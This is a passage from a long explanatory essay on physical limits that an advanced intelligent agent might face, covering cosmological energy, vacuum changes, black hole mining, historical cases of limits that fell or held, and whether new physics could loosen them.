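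Radiation left over from the big bang keeps space at about 3 kelvin today. In about 1.4 trillion years, that radiation will be colder than the radiation from the cosmological horizon, and the temperature of space will stop falling near 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is proportional to temperature, so a joule could then be used to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as today. By this estimate, the mass of the Earth could power more computing then than the mass of the whole observable universe could now.

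Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that the practical gain would be smaller. At 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, a civilisation as large as a supercluster would take about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, most errors would come from quantum effects that further cooling doesn't prevent. Space will reach that temperature in around 270 billion years, and waiting until then would multiply the amount of computing possible by about 300 million.

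Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) point out in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that this argument tacitly assumes the entropy from erased bits has to go into the background radiation. It can go into anything that isn't yet as disordered as its energy allows. For example, an agent with a hot rock and a cold rock can run an engine between them to erase bits, putting the entropy into the cold rock, until both are at the same temperature. No heat escapes into space, so the temperature of space makes no difference. Each bit of remaining order allows the agent to erase one bit, whether it does so today or in a trillion years.

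The present universe is full of such differences, for example between stars and planets. Until an agent controls all the matter it can reach and has used up all the differences within it, the agent gains nothing by waiting. After that, waiting helps by a factor that grows as the universe cools. Until then, the agent has a reason to take control of matter quickly, before that matter's order is lost to empty space. This seriously weakens aestivation as an explanation for why we see no aliens, since sleeping civilisations would be letting most of their resources go to waste.

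Bennett and colleagues also warn that both sides treat the background radiation as if it could absorb unlimited heat. A finite volume of space contains a finite number of photons, so the late gain from waiting might not exist either.

### Energy in an expanding universe

When a region of space expands to twice its width, its volume becomes eight times as large. The mass of the matter in it stays the same. The number of photons also stays the same, but each has half the energy because its wavelength has doubled. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, the region contains eight times as much of it. These changes in energy do not cancel out, and general relativity doesn't require them to.

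Energy conservation depends on a symmetry that the expanding universe as a whole lacks, because its geometry changes over time. The law still holds within a laboratory, as Adam Brown told Patel, so no device there can produce free energy. But it doesn't apply to someone who can take part in the expansion of the whole universe.

The growing supply of dark energy can't be used as fuel as long as its density stays constant, because an engine needs energy to flow from a higher state to a lower one and dark energy has no lower state to flow to. Brown's most ambitious suggestion is to provide a lower state.

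### Moving to another vacuum

In physics, a vacuum is a state in which the fields that fill space have settled into a minimum of energy, like a ball resting in a dip in hilly ground. The ball stays put even if there is a deeper dip beyond the next hill. The masses of particles, the strengths of forces and the cosmological constant may depend on which minimum the fields are in. If so, a civilisation could escape the limits set by our cosmological constant by moving to a vacuum where the constant is closer to zero.

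Brown thinks this would take something like a very precisely controlled particle accelerator, which would have to squeeze a field into a bubble of the new vacuum without making a black hole. Tension in the bubble's wall pulls it inwards, like the skin of a soap bubble, while the lower energy inside pushes it outwards. The bubble collapses unless it starts large enough, in which case it expands at nearly the speed of light.

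Nobody in the bubble's path could see it coming. If the new vacuum had a different strength of electromagnetism, chemistry would change and everyone the bubble reached would die. If its cosmological constant were negative, the space inside would eventually collapse. Brown considers most vacuums hostile to any kind of intelligence, and concludes that a civilisation able to do this would need a government that could stop individuals from trying it.

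Brown says this would change only the "low energy laws". Water, ice and steam feel very different, but the same laws govern the molecules in all three. Similarly, the deeper laws, whether string theory or something else, would be the same inside and outside the bubble. The agent would have avoided the limits on its future without breaking any law, and the speed of light would still limit it inside the bubble.

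Brown expects precision to be the difficulty, and energy to be much less of a problem. But a bubble with a slightly lower cosmological constant would also have to start out very large. The new constant must not be negative, so the bubble can gain at most the half a joule per cubic kilometre that our vacuum contains. The wall's tension pulls the bubble inwards. This effect weakens as the bubble gets larger, so the bubble grows only if its radius exceeds twice the tension divided by the energy gained per unit of volume. If the wall had the surface tension of water, and leaving gravity aside, the starting radius would have to be about 270,000 kilometres, most of the way to the Moon. Making the bubble would take no more energy than a quarter of a kilogram of matter contains, which fits Brown's expectation. A wall with higher tension would require a larger bubble.

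Sandberg and colleagues doubt that anyone could change the cosmological constant. They add that dark energy makes up about 68 per cent of the universe's energy, so even a slight change could release enough ordinary energy to be as destructive as a change of vacuum that went wrong. The change would also spread no faster than light, so it would never reach the whole universe.

The idea works only if other vacuums with suitable properties exist. Materials and fields with several minima are common in physics, but nobody has observed another vacuum of the universe. The claim that there is an enormous number of vacuums, called the landscape, comes from theories of quantum gravity that experiments haven't tested. Brown calls these questions "super speculative" and puts the chance that our big bang began as such a bubble at about 50 per cent. If DESI's hint is right, dark energy may come from a field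 that is still rolling downhill, in which case our universe isn't in a minimum.

Brown considers the proposal "just engineering" because it is consistent with the known laws of physics. That standard is too generous while the relevant laws are unknown, because failing to find a contradiction in an incomplete theory is much weaker evidence than deriving the result from a complete one. If Krauss and Starkman are right about finite memories, even a successful move to a vacuum with no cosmological constant wouldn't allow endless thought.

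### Mining black holes

A civilisation that had used up its stars might turn to black holes for energy. Left alone, a black hole with the mass of the Sun takes about 10⁵⁷ times the present age of the universe to radiate away its energy. Most of the radiation that leaves the horizon falls back in. In the early 1980s, William Unruh and Robert Wald suggested lowering a box on a rope, filling it with this radiation and hauling it up. Their method seemed able to empty a black hole in roughly the time light takes to cross it, which for the Sun's mass is about ten millionths of a second.

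Brown (2012), in *Tensile Strength and the Mining of Black Holes*, considered what a rope for mining a black hole could be made of. The null energy condition, which Alcubierre's warp drive violates, implies that a rope's tension can't exceed its mass per metre times the speed of light squared. In a stronger rope, vibrations would travel faster than light. Carbon nanotubes reach about a hundred-millionth of this limit.

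Even the strongest possible rope, hung all the way to the horizon, would use all its strength to hold itself up, leaving none for a box. Stopping the rope short frees some strength, but only enough for a box no heavier than the missing piece of rope. Using more ropes doesn't help, because together they become heavy enough to collapse into a black hole. Thinner ropes melt in the hot radiation near the horizon. The boxes also have to be so narrow that they collect no more radiation than bare strings would, since radiation can travel up a string without a box.

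For the largest black holes, Brown found that mining speeds up the emptying only by a fixed factor, so the time needed still grows with the cube of the mass. Even with arbitrarily light ropes, an agent would need about 10²⁵ years to empty a black hole with the mass of the Sun. The search for a way around the slowness of black hole radiation also revealed a limit on the strength of any rope.

Brown first suspected that fast mining must conflict with some principle about information, but the reasons for suspecting this proved unsound on closer thought. The new limit also depends on the number of dimensions of space, and Brown calculates that mining would be much more effective in a universe with more of them.

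An agent that wants energy may not need to mine large black holes, because small ones are hotter and radiate much faster. Brown told Patel that one could, in principle, feed matter into a small black hole as fast as it evaporates and collect nearly all the matter's energy as radiation, whereas splitting uranium in a power plant releases at best about a thousandth of the uranium's energy.

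## Learning from limits that fell and limits that stood

In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever find out what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were identifying elements in the Sun from its light. People who doubt today's physical limits like to tell stories of this kind. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining designs for perpetual motion machines. It was right, but its decision makes a less interesting story because all that followed was 250 years without a working machine.

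Collections of famous errors are therefore a poor guide to how often limits fail. Suppose scientists have stated 100 limits and 10 later fell. If popular histories mention 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the 90 that held, their readers will think that nearly half of all limits fall. Textbooks have the opposite bias, because their editors delete limits that turn out to be wrong. The famous errors are still good evidence about why limits fail.

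### Forecasts mistaken for limits

Comte accepted that astronomers could measure the distances, sizes and movements of stars. But he assumed that finding out what something is made of requires a sample, and no law of physics supports that assumption. Each element absorbs its own set of colours, which leaves dark lines in the light of any star that contains it. Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of these lines in sunlight two decades before Comte wrote, but nobody yet knew what caused them.

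In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". He had good reason, since physicists split nuclei by firing particles at them and nearly all the particles missed, so the process used much more energy than it released.

The limit Rutherford described applied to one method. Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's remark in a newspaper and soon thought of another. If a neutron could split a nucleus and release two more neutrons, the reaction would spread by itself. After 80 doublings it would have split about 10²⁴ nuclei, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in 1938 that neutrons split uranium, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in 1942.

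### Seeing past the diffraction limit

In 1873 Ernst Abbe showed that a light microscope can't distinguish details closer together than about half a wavelength, because light waves spread out as they pass through a lens. *Resolution in super-resolution microscopy* (Prakash, Baddeley and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as about 200 to 300 nanometres for modern microscopes that image cells labelled with glowing molecules. Proteins are far smaller, so they appear as a blur.

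Abbe's limit follows from the physics of waves and is still true. But it applies to molecules that glow at the same time, and biologists can make them glow at different times.

One method, STED, excites all the molecules in a small spot and then uses a ring-shaped beam to switch off those near its edge. Only the molecules in the middle still glow, so the detected light comes from a known position. Diffraction blurs the ring too, but a stronger beam switches off molecules closer to the ring's centre. Making the glowing patch ten times narrower takes roughly a hundred times the intensity.

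Another method makes a few molecules blink at a time. Each appears as a blurred spot, but if the spot contains only one molecule, that molecule must be near the centre. The error in locating it shrinks with the square root of the number of photons. If photons from a molecule typically land about 100 nanometres from the centre, 100 photons locate the molecule to within about 10 nanometres.

| Method | Typical performance |
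|---|---|
| Conventional microscope | Distinguishes details 200–300 nanometres apart |
| Structured illumination, which lights the sample with stripes | 90–130 nanometres apart |
| STED | About 50 nanometres apart in flat images |
| Locating blinking molecules | Locates each molecule to within 10–20 nanometres |
| MINFLUX, which combines blinking with a patterned beam | Locates each molecule to within 1–5 nanometres |

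Structured illumination improves on Abbe's figure by at most a factor of about two, because diffraction also limits how fine the stripes can be. The improvement from STED and blinking has no fixed maximum. *Biofilm Analysis by Confocal Microscopy* reports that early STED microscopes reached 80 nanometres and improved versions have reached 10.

These methods have drawbacks that Abbe's limit doesn't cover. Prakash and colleagues explain that the blinking method needs more than 10,000 raw images for one picture, so it usually works only on dead, chemically fixed cells, and that the intense light used in STED can damage living ones. Stefan Hell, Eric Betzig and William Moerner shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Physics Today's *chemistry nobel honors developers of superresolution microscopy* describes them as having skirted a limit that still holds.

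### Measuring past the standard quantum limit

LIGO, a pair of gravitational-wave detectors in the United States, uses lasers to track mirrors at the ends of four-kilometre tunnels. Quantum mechanics seems to set a minimum error for such measurements, called the standard quantum limit. *LIGO operates with quantum noise below the Standard Quantum Limit* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2024) derives this limit from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

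1. Measuring a mirror's position with an error of Δx disturbs its momentum by at least ħ/(2Δx).
2. The disturbance makes a mirror of mass m drift. After a time τ, this adds ħτ/(2mΔx) to the uncertainty in its position.
3. A more precise first measurement therefore makes the next one less predictable. The best compromise is to make the two errors equal, at √(ħτ/2m).

For one of LIGO's 40-kilogram mirrors and a hundredth of a second, that is about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, less than a ten-thousandth of a proton's width.

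This derivation treats the two errors as independent, which is correct if the photons in the laser beam are uncorrelated. In the 1980s, theorists realised that suitable correlations between the light and the mirrors would make the errors partly cancel. One way to create such correlations is to add squeezed light, which has less quantum uncertainty than usual in one property and more in another. The uncertainty principle allows this because it sets a minimum only for the product of the two uncertainties.

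Jia and colleagues first beat the limit in 2020, at frequencies between 30 and 50 hertz, but the squeezing added noise at other frequencies and made the detector less sensitive overall. They then built a 300-metre optical cavity that adjusts the squeezing to suit each frequency. Between 35 and 75 hertz, the upgraded detectors have up to 3 decibels less quantum noise than the limit, or as little as half the noise power, and they are more sensitive across most of their range. *LIGO Detector Characterization* (2026) reports further progress at higher frequencies. One detector achieved at least 4.5 decibels of squeezing for 27 per cent of its observing time in the last part of the latest run, up from 4 per cent in the first part.

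The uncertainty principle still applies to all these measurements. The lack of correlation between photons was a property of the laser beam that physicists could change.

### Theorems that covered less than people thought

A no-go theorem applies only where its assumptions hold. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) compares these assumptions to the dials of a combination lock, which theorists can turn until they find a setting that works.

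In the 1930s, Lev Landau and Rudolf Peierls argued that crystals one atom thick could not exist. Heat makes the atoms in any crystal wobble, and in a flat sheet the wobbles accumulate over long distances until the atoms are badly out of place. David Mermin later extended this argument, and experiments seemed to confirm it, since thin films usually break up while still dozens of atoms thick. Then in 2004 Andre Geim, Konstantin Novoselov and their colleagues used adhesive tape to peel graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, off graphite.

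*Electronic properties of graphene* (2012) explains that physicists had loosely interpreted the theorem, which applies to infinite sheets with short-range forces between the atoms. The average square of the wobble grows only with the logarithm of the sheet's width, so its value in a flat sheet a metre wide would be about twice that in one a hundredth of a millimetre wide. Real graphene isn't flat, either. *The structure of suspended graphene sheets* points out that the theory forbids perfect crystals in two-dimensional space, but not nearly perfect ones in three-dimensional space. Geim and Novoselov suggest in *The rise of graphene* that gentle ripples help stabilise the sheet.

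Theorists could have worked some of this out earlier. *On the Hohenberg-Mermin-Wagner theorem and its limitations* (Halperin, 2018) describes a 1987 model of elastic membranes which predicts that a freely suspended sheet stays flat overall at low temperatures. But that prediction would not have been enough to find graphene, because single layers are extremely rare among thousands of thicker flakes and show up under an ordinary microscope only on a silicon wafer whose oxide coating has the right thickness. A coating of 315 nanometres instead of 300 can make them invisible. Geim and Novoselov think that without this way of seeing single layers, graphene would probably still be undiscovered.

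In graphene's case the theorem was sound, but people applied it too widely. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only probabilities, and some physicists hoped that "hidden variables" would determine each result in advance. John von Neumann seemed to have proved in 1932 that this was impossible, but his proof had a worse problem than the graphene theorem. It assumed that if one quantity is the sum of two others, its hidden value must be the sum of their hidden values, even if nobody can measure all three together.

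A particle's spin shows why this is unreasonable. In suitable units, measuring the spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. The spin along a diagonal is the sum of the horizontal and vertical spins divided by √2. If the hidden values added up in the same way, the diagonal spin would have to be 0, +√2 or −√2, which no measurement gives. Quantum mechanics requires only the averages to add up this way.

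Grete Hermann criticised the assumption in 1935, but few physicists noticed. In 1952 David Bohm published a theory with hidden variables that made the same predictions as quantum mechanics. According to *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013), John Bell then explained why the existing proofs fell far short of ruling out hidden variables. Bell also proved a narrower theorem, which rules them out unless distant events can influence each other faster than light or some other basic assumption fails. Experiments have repeatedly confirmed the predictions the theorem relies on. Bohm's theory includes faster-than-light influences, but nobody could use them to send a message.

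In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that symmetries of space and time can't combine, except trivially, with symmetries that relate different kinds of particle. They considered only symmetries that leave a particle's spin unchanged. In the early 1970s, physicists developed supersymmetry, which pairs particles of different spin and so falls outside the theorem. In 1975 Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius proved a new theorem that allows supersymmetry but little else. Colliders have so far found none of the partner particles that supersymmetry predicts. A possibility that a theorem leaves open may still not occur in nature.

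Maldacena's equivalence, the best example of the holographic principle, also falls outside a no-go theorem. It gets gravity from an ordinary quantum theory without gravity, which the Weinberg-Witten theorem seems to rule out. Hossenfelder mentions this theorem, which restricts theories in which gravity emerges from something else. The theorem assumes that both theories describe the same space, but in Maldacena's equivalence gravity operates in a space with an extra dimension.

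### Limits that stood

In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out the most efficient way to turn heat into work. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and releases it at a lower temperature T₂ can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of that heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For an engine running between 600 °C and 27 °C, the limit is about 66 per cent.

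Carnot wrongly believed that heat was a fluid that could not be created or destroyed. His limit on the efficiency of engines survived because his argument relied mainly on the impossibility of perpetual motion. An ideal engine can run backwards, using work to return heat to the hot side. If a more efficient engine existed, it could drive the ideal one backwards with work left over, and the pair could produce work forever with nothing else changing. Around 1850, Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson replaced the fluid with the modern account of heat and kept Carnot's limit.

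The limit applies only to engines that run on heat. A fuel cell turns the chemical energy of hydrogen directly into electricity, and at room temperature it could in theory convert about 83 per cent of the energy that burning the hydrogen would release. A heat engine with both sides at room temperature would produce no work.

Conservation of energy came closest to failing in the 1920s. In beta decay, a nucleus emits an electron and turns into another kind of nucleus. Each decay should release the same amount of energy, but the electrons came out with anything from almost none to a fixed maximum. Some physicists thought the electrons all started with the maximum and lost some of it on the way out. In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested this by enclosing a radioactive sample in a device that captured the electrons and measured their heat. If the electrons had lost energy inside the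 sample, the device would have recorded the maximum for every decay, but it recorded only about a third of that.

Niels Bohr suggested that energy might be conserved only on average. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that unseen particles, now called neutrinos, carried off the missing energy. This looked like an excuse at the time, because nobody could detect the particles. But the electrons' energies had a sharp maximum, which was easier to explain if every decay released a fixed total, and Enrico Fermi built a successful theory on Pauli's idea. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos from a nuclear reactor.

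### Principles that broke after a long success

Energy conservation has survived many attempts to break it, but a principle can survive many such attempts and still be false. Alchemists failed for centuries to turn other metals into gold, and by the nineteenth century chemists had good reason to believe that no element could become another. Then in 1901 Rutherford and Frederick Soddy found that thorium was turning into a different element by itself.

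The earlier failures were evidence, but they all came from the same range of energies. Chemical reactions rearrange the outer electrons of atoms, and changing the nucleus typically involves about a million times as much energy per atom. Another century of experiments with furnaces and acids would have added almost no evidence. Attempts at perpetual motion have used weights, magnets, heat, chemistry and electricity, so their failure is stronger evidence.

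Mirror symmetry had a similar gap in its evidence. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang noticed that nobody had checked whether the force behind beta decay works the same way in a mirror. Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues tested this by cooling radioactive cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and using a magnetic field to line up the spins of its nuclei. More electrons came out against the direction of the spins than along it. In a mirror image of the experiment, more would come out along the spins, so the force does not work the same way in a mirror.

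### AI and conjectured limits in mathematics

In the past few months, AI systems have settled several conjectures about how much work a computation needs. These conjectured limits differ from physical ones because an agent can prove or disprove them by reasoning alone.

Two of the best-known conjectures turned out to be false. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and computer scientists conjectured that no method could have an exponent below 2. They also conjectured that no method for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places could have an exponent below 3. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both using an algorithm found by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The exponents fell from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995.

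The gains are tiny. Even for a trillion numbers, the lower exponent in 3SUM would save only about 2 per cent of the steps, and the new method's overheads would probably outweigh that saving. But the conjectures are still false, because they ruled out any such improvement.

Earlier proofs that seemed to support these conjectures covered only restricted kinds of algorithm, such as those that find routes just by adding and comparing distances. The new algorithm removes the distances and multiplies whole numbers instead, using an identity published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. A related conjecture, about checking whether a logical formula can be true, remains open because the new method doesn't speed up that problem.

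Other results have confirmed limits or made them stricter. In November, a system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) and running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains that most large quantum speedups depend on a rare pattern in the data, and that nobody knew whether they were possible for random data. The proof rules out such speedups for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs.

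Some people immediately read too much into this result, as physicists once had with the theorem about flat crystals. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) complains about a claim that the proof ended hopes of quantum computers outperforming ordinary ones. The proof doesn't affect quantum simulation of chemistry or the quantum method for factoring large numbers, which uses a repeating pattern. Large speedups on random data also remain possible for some problems that require more than a yes-or-no answer.

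Later that month, OpenAI proved a limit stricter than many experts expected. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the old conjecture that computers could multiply two large grids of numbers almost as fast as they could write them down. Doubling the width of the grids multiplies the work by about 4.8, rather than the factor of about 4 that the conjecture implied.

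More intelligence can tighten a limit as well as remove it. Either might happen with the holographic bound, since part of the problem is mathematical. An AI system might prove that the bound follows from a particular theory of quantum gravity, or find a counterexample within that theory. Experiments would still have to test whether the theory describes our universe.

### Using the record to judge a limit

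We can distinguish most of the physical limits that fell from those that stood by asking whether the limit followed from a stated law and whether anyone had tested that law under the relevant conditions.

| Supposed limit | Did a stated law support it? | Had anyone tested the law under the relevant conditions? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can learn what stars are made of | No | There was no law to test | Fell |
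| Nobody can get useful power from atoms | No | There was no law to test | Fell |
| Light microscopes can't show details below 200 nanometres | Yes, if the molecules glow together | Yes | Holds, but biologists went round it |
| Nobody can measure more finely than the standard quantum limit | Yes, if the photons are uncorrelated | Yes | Holds, but physicists went round it |
| No element can turn into another | Yes | Only at chemical energies | Broke |
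| The laws are the same in a mirror | Yes | Not for the force behind beta decay | Broke |
| Energy is conserved in beta decay | Yes | Not before the 1920s | Holds |
| No heat engine can beat Carnot's limit | Yes | Yes | Holds, but fuel cells go round it |

The last few rows show how much these questions can tell us. Energy conservation and mirror symmetry had the same gap in their evidence, but only energy conservation survived. Such a gap is a reason to doubt a limit, but not to expect it to fail. Carnot's case raises a different problem, because anyone who rejected his theory of heat might have rejected his limit too. It would have been better to ask which premises his argument for the limit needed.

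For several of the limits that fell or that people got around, the key idea or evidence was available long before anyone made full use of it. Fraunhofer had recorded the dark lines in sunlight, theorists had described how to beat the standard quantum limit, and the identity behind the 3SUM algorithm was 45 years old. An agent that had read everything and could combine it well might have moved faster in each case. But reading would have helped little with turning one element into another, because there was hardly any evidence that elements could change before radioactivity was discovered in 1896. Knowledge was also not enough at LIGO, where engineers knew what to do for decades before they could do it.

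By these tests, the holographic bound is least secure for objects close to becoming black holes. Like energy conservation and mirror symmetry before anyone had tested them in beta decay, it fits everything physicists have observed, but they have made no observations in the range where it would matter.

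## Judging what undiscovered physics could offer an intelligent agent

Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house might have run cold river water over the floors. A drawing of an air conditioner would not have helped them, because they didn't know that a liquid absorbs heat when it evaporates or that electricity can drive a motor. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page from a reference site about advanced AI, uses this example to explain strong uncontainability. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can use facts we don't know to make plans that we wouldn't expect to work even if we saw them in advance.

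A much more intelligent agent might be as far ahead of us as we are of people in the eleventh century. People in every earlier century did not know important parts of physics, and it would be surprising if ours were the first generation to have the true laws.

### Surprising machines and broken laws

Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* adds that most things in the world affect many others, so there are usually more ways to reach a goal than anyone has listed. For example, the circuits in a computer built to play chess might also work as a radio.

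Experts can overlook such possibilities too. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander who had taught physics and chemistry, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. To someone who doesn't know a lot of nuclear physics, pushing two inert lumps of metal together sounds like an absurd way to destroy a city.

Nielsen also argues that understanding changes how people search. Water molecules can form so many arrangements that billions of years of random motion have produced only a tiny fraction of them, but someone who understood water very well could look directly for the unusual ones. So if something has never happened by chance, that is only weak evidence that nobody could make it happen.

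However, the air conditioner and the bomb both obey conservation of energy and the second law of thermodynamics. They surprised people who didn't know the relevant laws or who knew only chemical explosives. These examples are good evidence that an intelligent agent would build things we don't expect, but much weaker evidence that it would break a precisely stated and well-tested law. To judge that, we need to look at what has happened to successful theories.

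### Whether present theories will fail too

The pessimistic meta-induction is the argument that because past successful theories proved false, present ones probably are too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* says most of the current debate is about a 1981 version by the philosopher Larry Laudan. Laudan argued that many theories predicted successfully even though they described things that don't exist, such as the ether that physicists once thought carried light.

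The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes two main replies to the argument. Some philosophers say it is fallacious, and others say that theories change less than it implies.

One alleged fallacy is inferring a failure rate from a list of failures. Suppose a historian finds 20 successful theories that turned out to be false. If there have been 25 successful theories in all, a new one is probably false, but if there have been 2,000, it is probably true. Nobody knows the total, and it isn't clear what counts as one theory. Defenders of the argument reply that a few failures are enough to show that a theory can succeed without being true. That is a good reason not to be certain of any limit, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a limit is to fail.

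Fahrbach (2009), in *How the Growth of Science Ended Theory Change*, points out that at least 80 per cent of all scientific work dates from after about 1950. He argues that the best theories have been stable over that period, so the failures of older theories are a poor guide to the present. But if science grows exponentially, most scientific work is always recent. If the total doubles every 20 years, 80 per cent of it is always less than about 46 years old. Physicists could have made the same argument in 1900, just before relativity and quantum mechanics. Also, almost none of the work since 1950 came close to the conditions where the holographic bound might fail.

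The other reply is that the parts of old theories responsible for their success usually survive. Critics object that it is easy to pick out those parts once we know what survived. In physics, though, one can calculate how closely the old and new theories agree. Relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, but the two theories' values for the kinetic energy of an airliner flying at 250 metres per second differ by less than one part in a trillion. Whatever replaces relativity can likewise differ greatly from it only where nobody has measured, or in effects too small for anyone to have noticed.

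### New theories add limits as well as powers

In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) accept that nobody can refute the pessimistic meta-induction, but they give two reasons to doubt that new physics will free anyone from physical limits. Science mostly accumulates, as when Einstein explained gravity further without abolishing it, and new physics has tended to restrict what is possible.

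| New theory | What it ruled out | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity | Signals faster than light | Using mass as a source of energy |
| Quantum mechanics | Knowing a particle's exact position and momentum together; copying an unknown quantum state | Lasers, transistors and fast factoring of large numbers |
| Quantum theory combined with gravity (incomplete) | Storing more information in a region than its surface area allows, if the holographic bound is true | Getting energy out of black holes, if Hawking was right |

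Discoveries in physics have tightened the limit on information storage. In classical physics, a single particle could hold unlimited information, because its position could encode any number of digits. Quantum mechanics made the storage capacity of a box finite, and gravity seems to reduce it further.

This record is less reassuring than it looks, because the older theories had few limits to loosen. Newton's mechanics had no maximum speed, so relativity could only add one. Present theories do have maximum values, which a correction could raise or lower. Sandberg and Manheim also concede that some new results may loosen limits. They argue that even if physicists reject most of the limits we know, it won't follow that there are none, but an agent trying to exceed one particular limit only needs that one to fail.

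### Carroll's argument about everyday physics

Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that physicists already know all the basic laws that matter in everyday life, including chemistry, biology and present technology. These laws, which he calls the Core Theory, describe the known particles and forces, including gravity where it is weak. They leave out black holes, the early universe and dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity holds galaxies together.

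*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on the blog Computational Complexity about an earlier version of this claim, objects that leading thinkers in many periods would have said the same, including the ancient Greeks and physicists after Newton. Carroll answers that Newton's theory gave no sign of where it would break down. The Core Theory is a quantum field theory, and such theories come with a stated range. What happens at very high energies has almost no effect on their predictions at low energies, so a theory that passes tests up to some energy should also work below it.

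Accelerators have tested the Core Theory in collisions of up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 electronvolts, and even fusing two hydrogen nuclei releases only about 2 × 10⁷ electronvolts. Carroll generously puts the upper end of everyday physics at 10⁹ electronvolts, a hundredth of what accelerators have reached.

An unknown particle could still matter if physicists had somehow missed it. Carroll argues that they would have found it:

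1. To affect a brain or a battery, the particle would have to interact with ordinary matter, for example by bouncing off electrons.
2. Quantum field theory has a property called crossing symmetry. It implies that if a particle can bounce off an electron, a collision between an electron and its antiparticle can also create it.
3. Physicists at CERN used such collisions to make Z bosons, which quickly decay into lighter particles. Each additional kind of particle that a Z boson could turn into would make it decay faster.
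4. The measured rate corresponds to 2.984 kinds of neutrino, with an uncertainty of 0.008. The Core Theory has three.
5. So no unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ electronvolts interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do.

Neutrinos hardly interact with matter. About 10²¹ of them pass through a person in a lifetime, and roughly one hits an atom. Heavier unknown particles could interact more strongly, but they must be rare, because together they can't outweigh the dark matter. If each had a mass of 10¹¹ electronvolts, there could be at most about three per litre of space.

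Carroll also considers unknown forces. A new force that reaches further than a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity, or experimenters would have noticed it. One that reaches only a thousandth of a millimetre could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but would still be 10²⁷ times weaker than electromagnetism and so too weak to matter.

Carroll lists some loopholes in his argument. A force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a brain produces it but a melon made from the same particles doesn't. As far as he knows, nobody has looked into this carefully. The outcomes of quantum measurements might also follow some subtle pattern instead of being random. More importantly for the limits considered here, his argument assumes quantum mechanics and relativity, so it isn't independent evidence for either and needn't persuade someone who doubts that the speed of light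 is a limit.

An agent could also go beyond everyday conditions by building larger accelerators. Carroll expects little from this because undiscovered particles either decay almost at once or barely interact with matter. He thinks the pion, a particle found in 1947, was the last discovery in fundamental physics to be used in technology. But that record covers fewer than 80 years of human engineering. His argument also doesn't apply near black holes, where gravity is strong.

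For example, learning to turn dark matter into energy might help an agent without breaking any physical limit. According to Sandberg and Manheim, ordinary matter makes up only about 6.5 per cent of the mass in and around our galaxy, so an agent that could also use dark matter could have about 15 times as much fuel. But dark matter is spread so thinly that it would be hard to collect. At the density Carroll gives for our part of the galaxy, a cubic kilometre of space contains enough to yield about as much energy as burning three grams of sugar.

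### What the absence of visitors suggests

The apparent absence of other civilisations is also evidence about what undiscovered physics might allow. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of them when they could have arisen around so many stars. A civilisation that set out a million years ago could have reached us only from our own galaxy or its small neighbours if its ships couldn't outrun light, but from anywhere if they could travel arbitrarily fast. The absence of visitors is therefore harder to explain if faster-than-light travel is possible.

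Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that such travel is possible. They put the chance of our seeing no visitors at 90 per cent if it is impossible and 45 per cent if it is possible. Seeing none should lower their estimate that it is possible from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

The drop would be smaller if civilisations are extremely rare, or if they travel but avoid us. Nielsen's notes open with a 1978 passage in which the astronomer Carl Sagan called it premature to conclude from their absence that there are few advanced civilisations. The evidence would also fit a method of travel that needs equipment at both ends. For example, the mouths of a wormhole might have to be carried into place slower than light, and nobody may have brought one here yet. The Fermi paradox doesn't help us judge whether the holographic bound can be overcome, because a civilisation that stored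 more data in a region than the bound allows might look no different from here.

### General relativity from three frames of video

One argument for the pessimistic view of science, from the philosopher Kyle Stanford, is that scientists regularly fail to think of theories that fit their evidence as well as the one they accept, and that such theories are often accepted later. This suggests that intelligence alone might help, because a more intelligent agent could think of more of these theories. It is less clear whether the agent could tell which one was true without new data.

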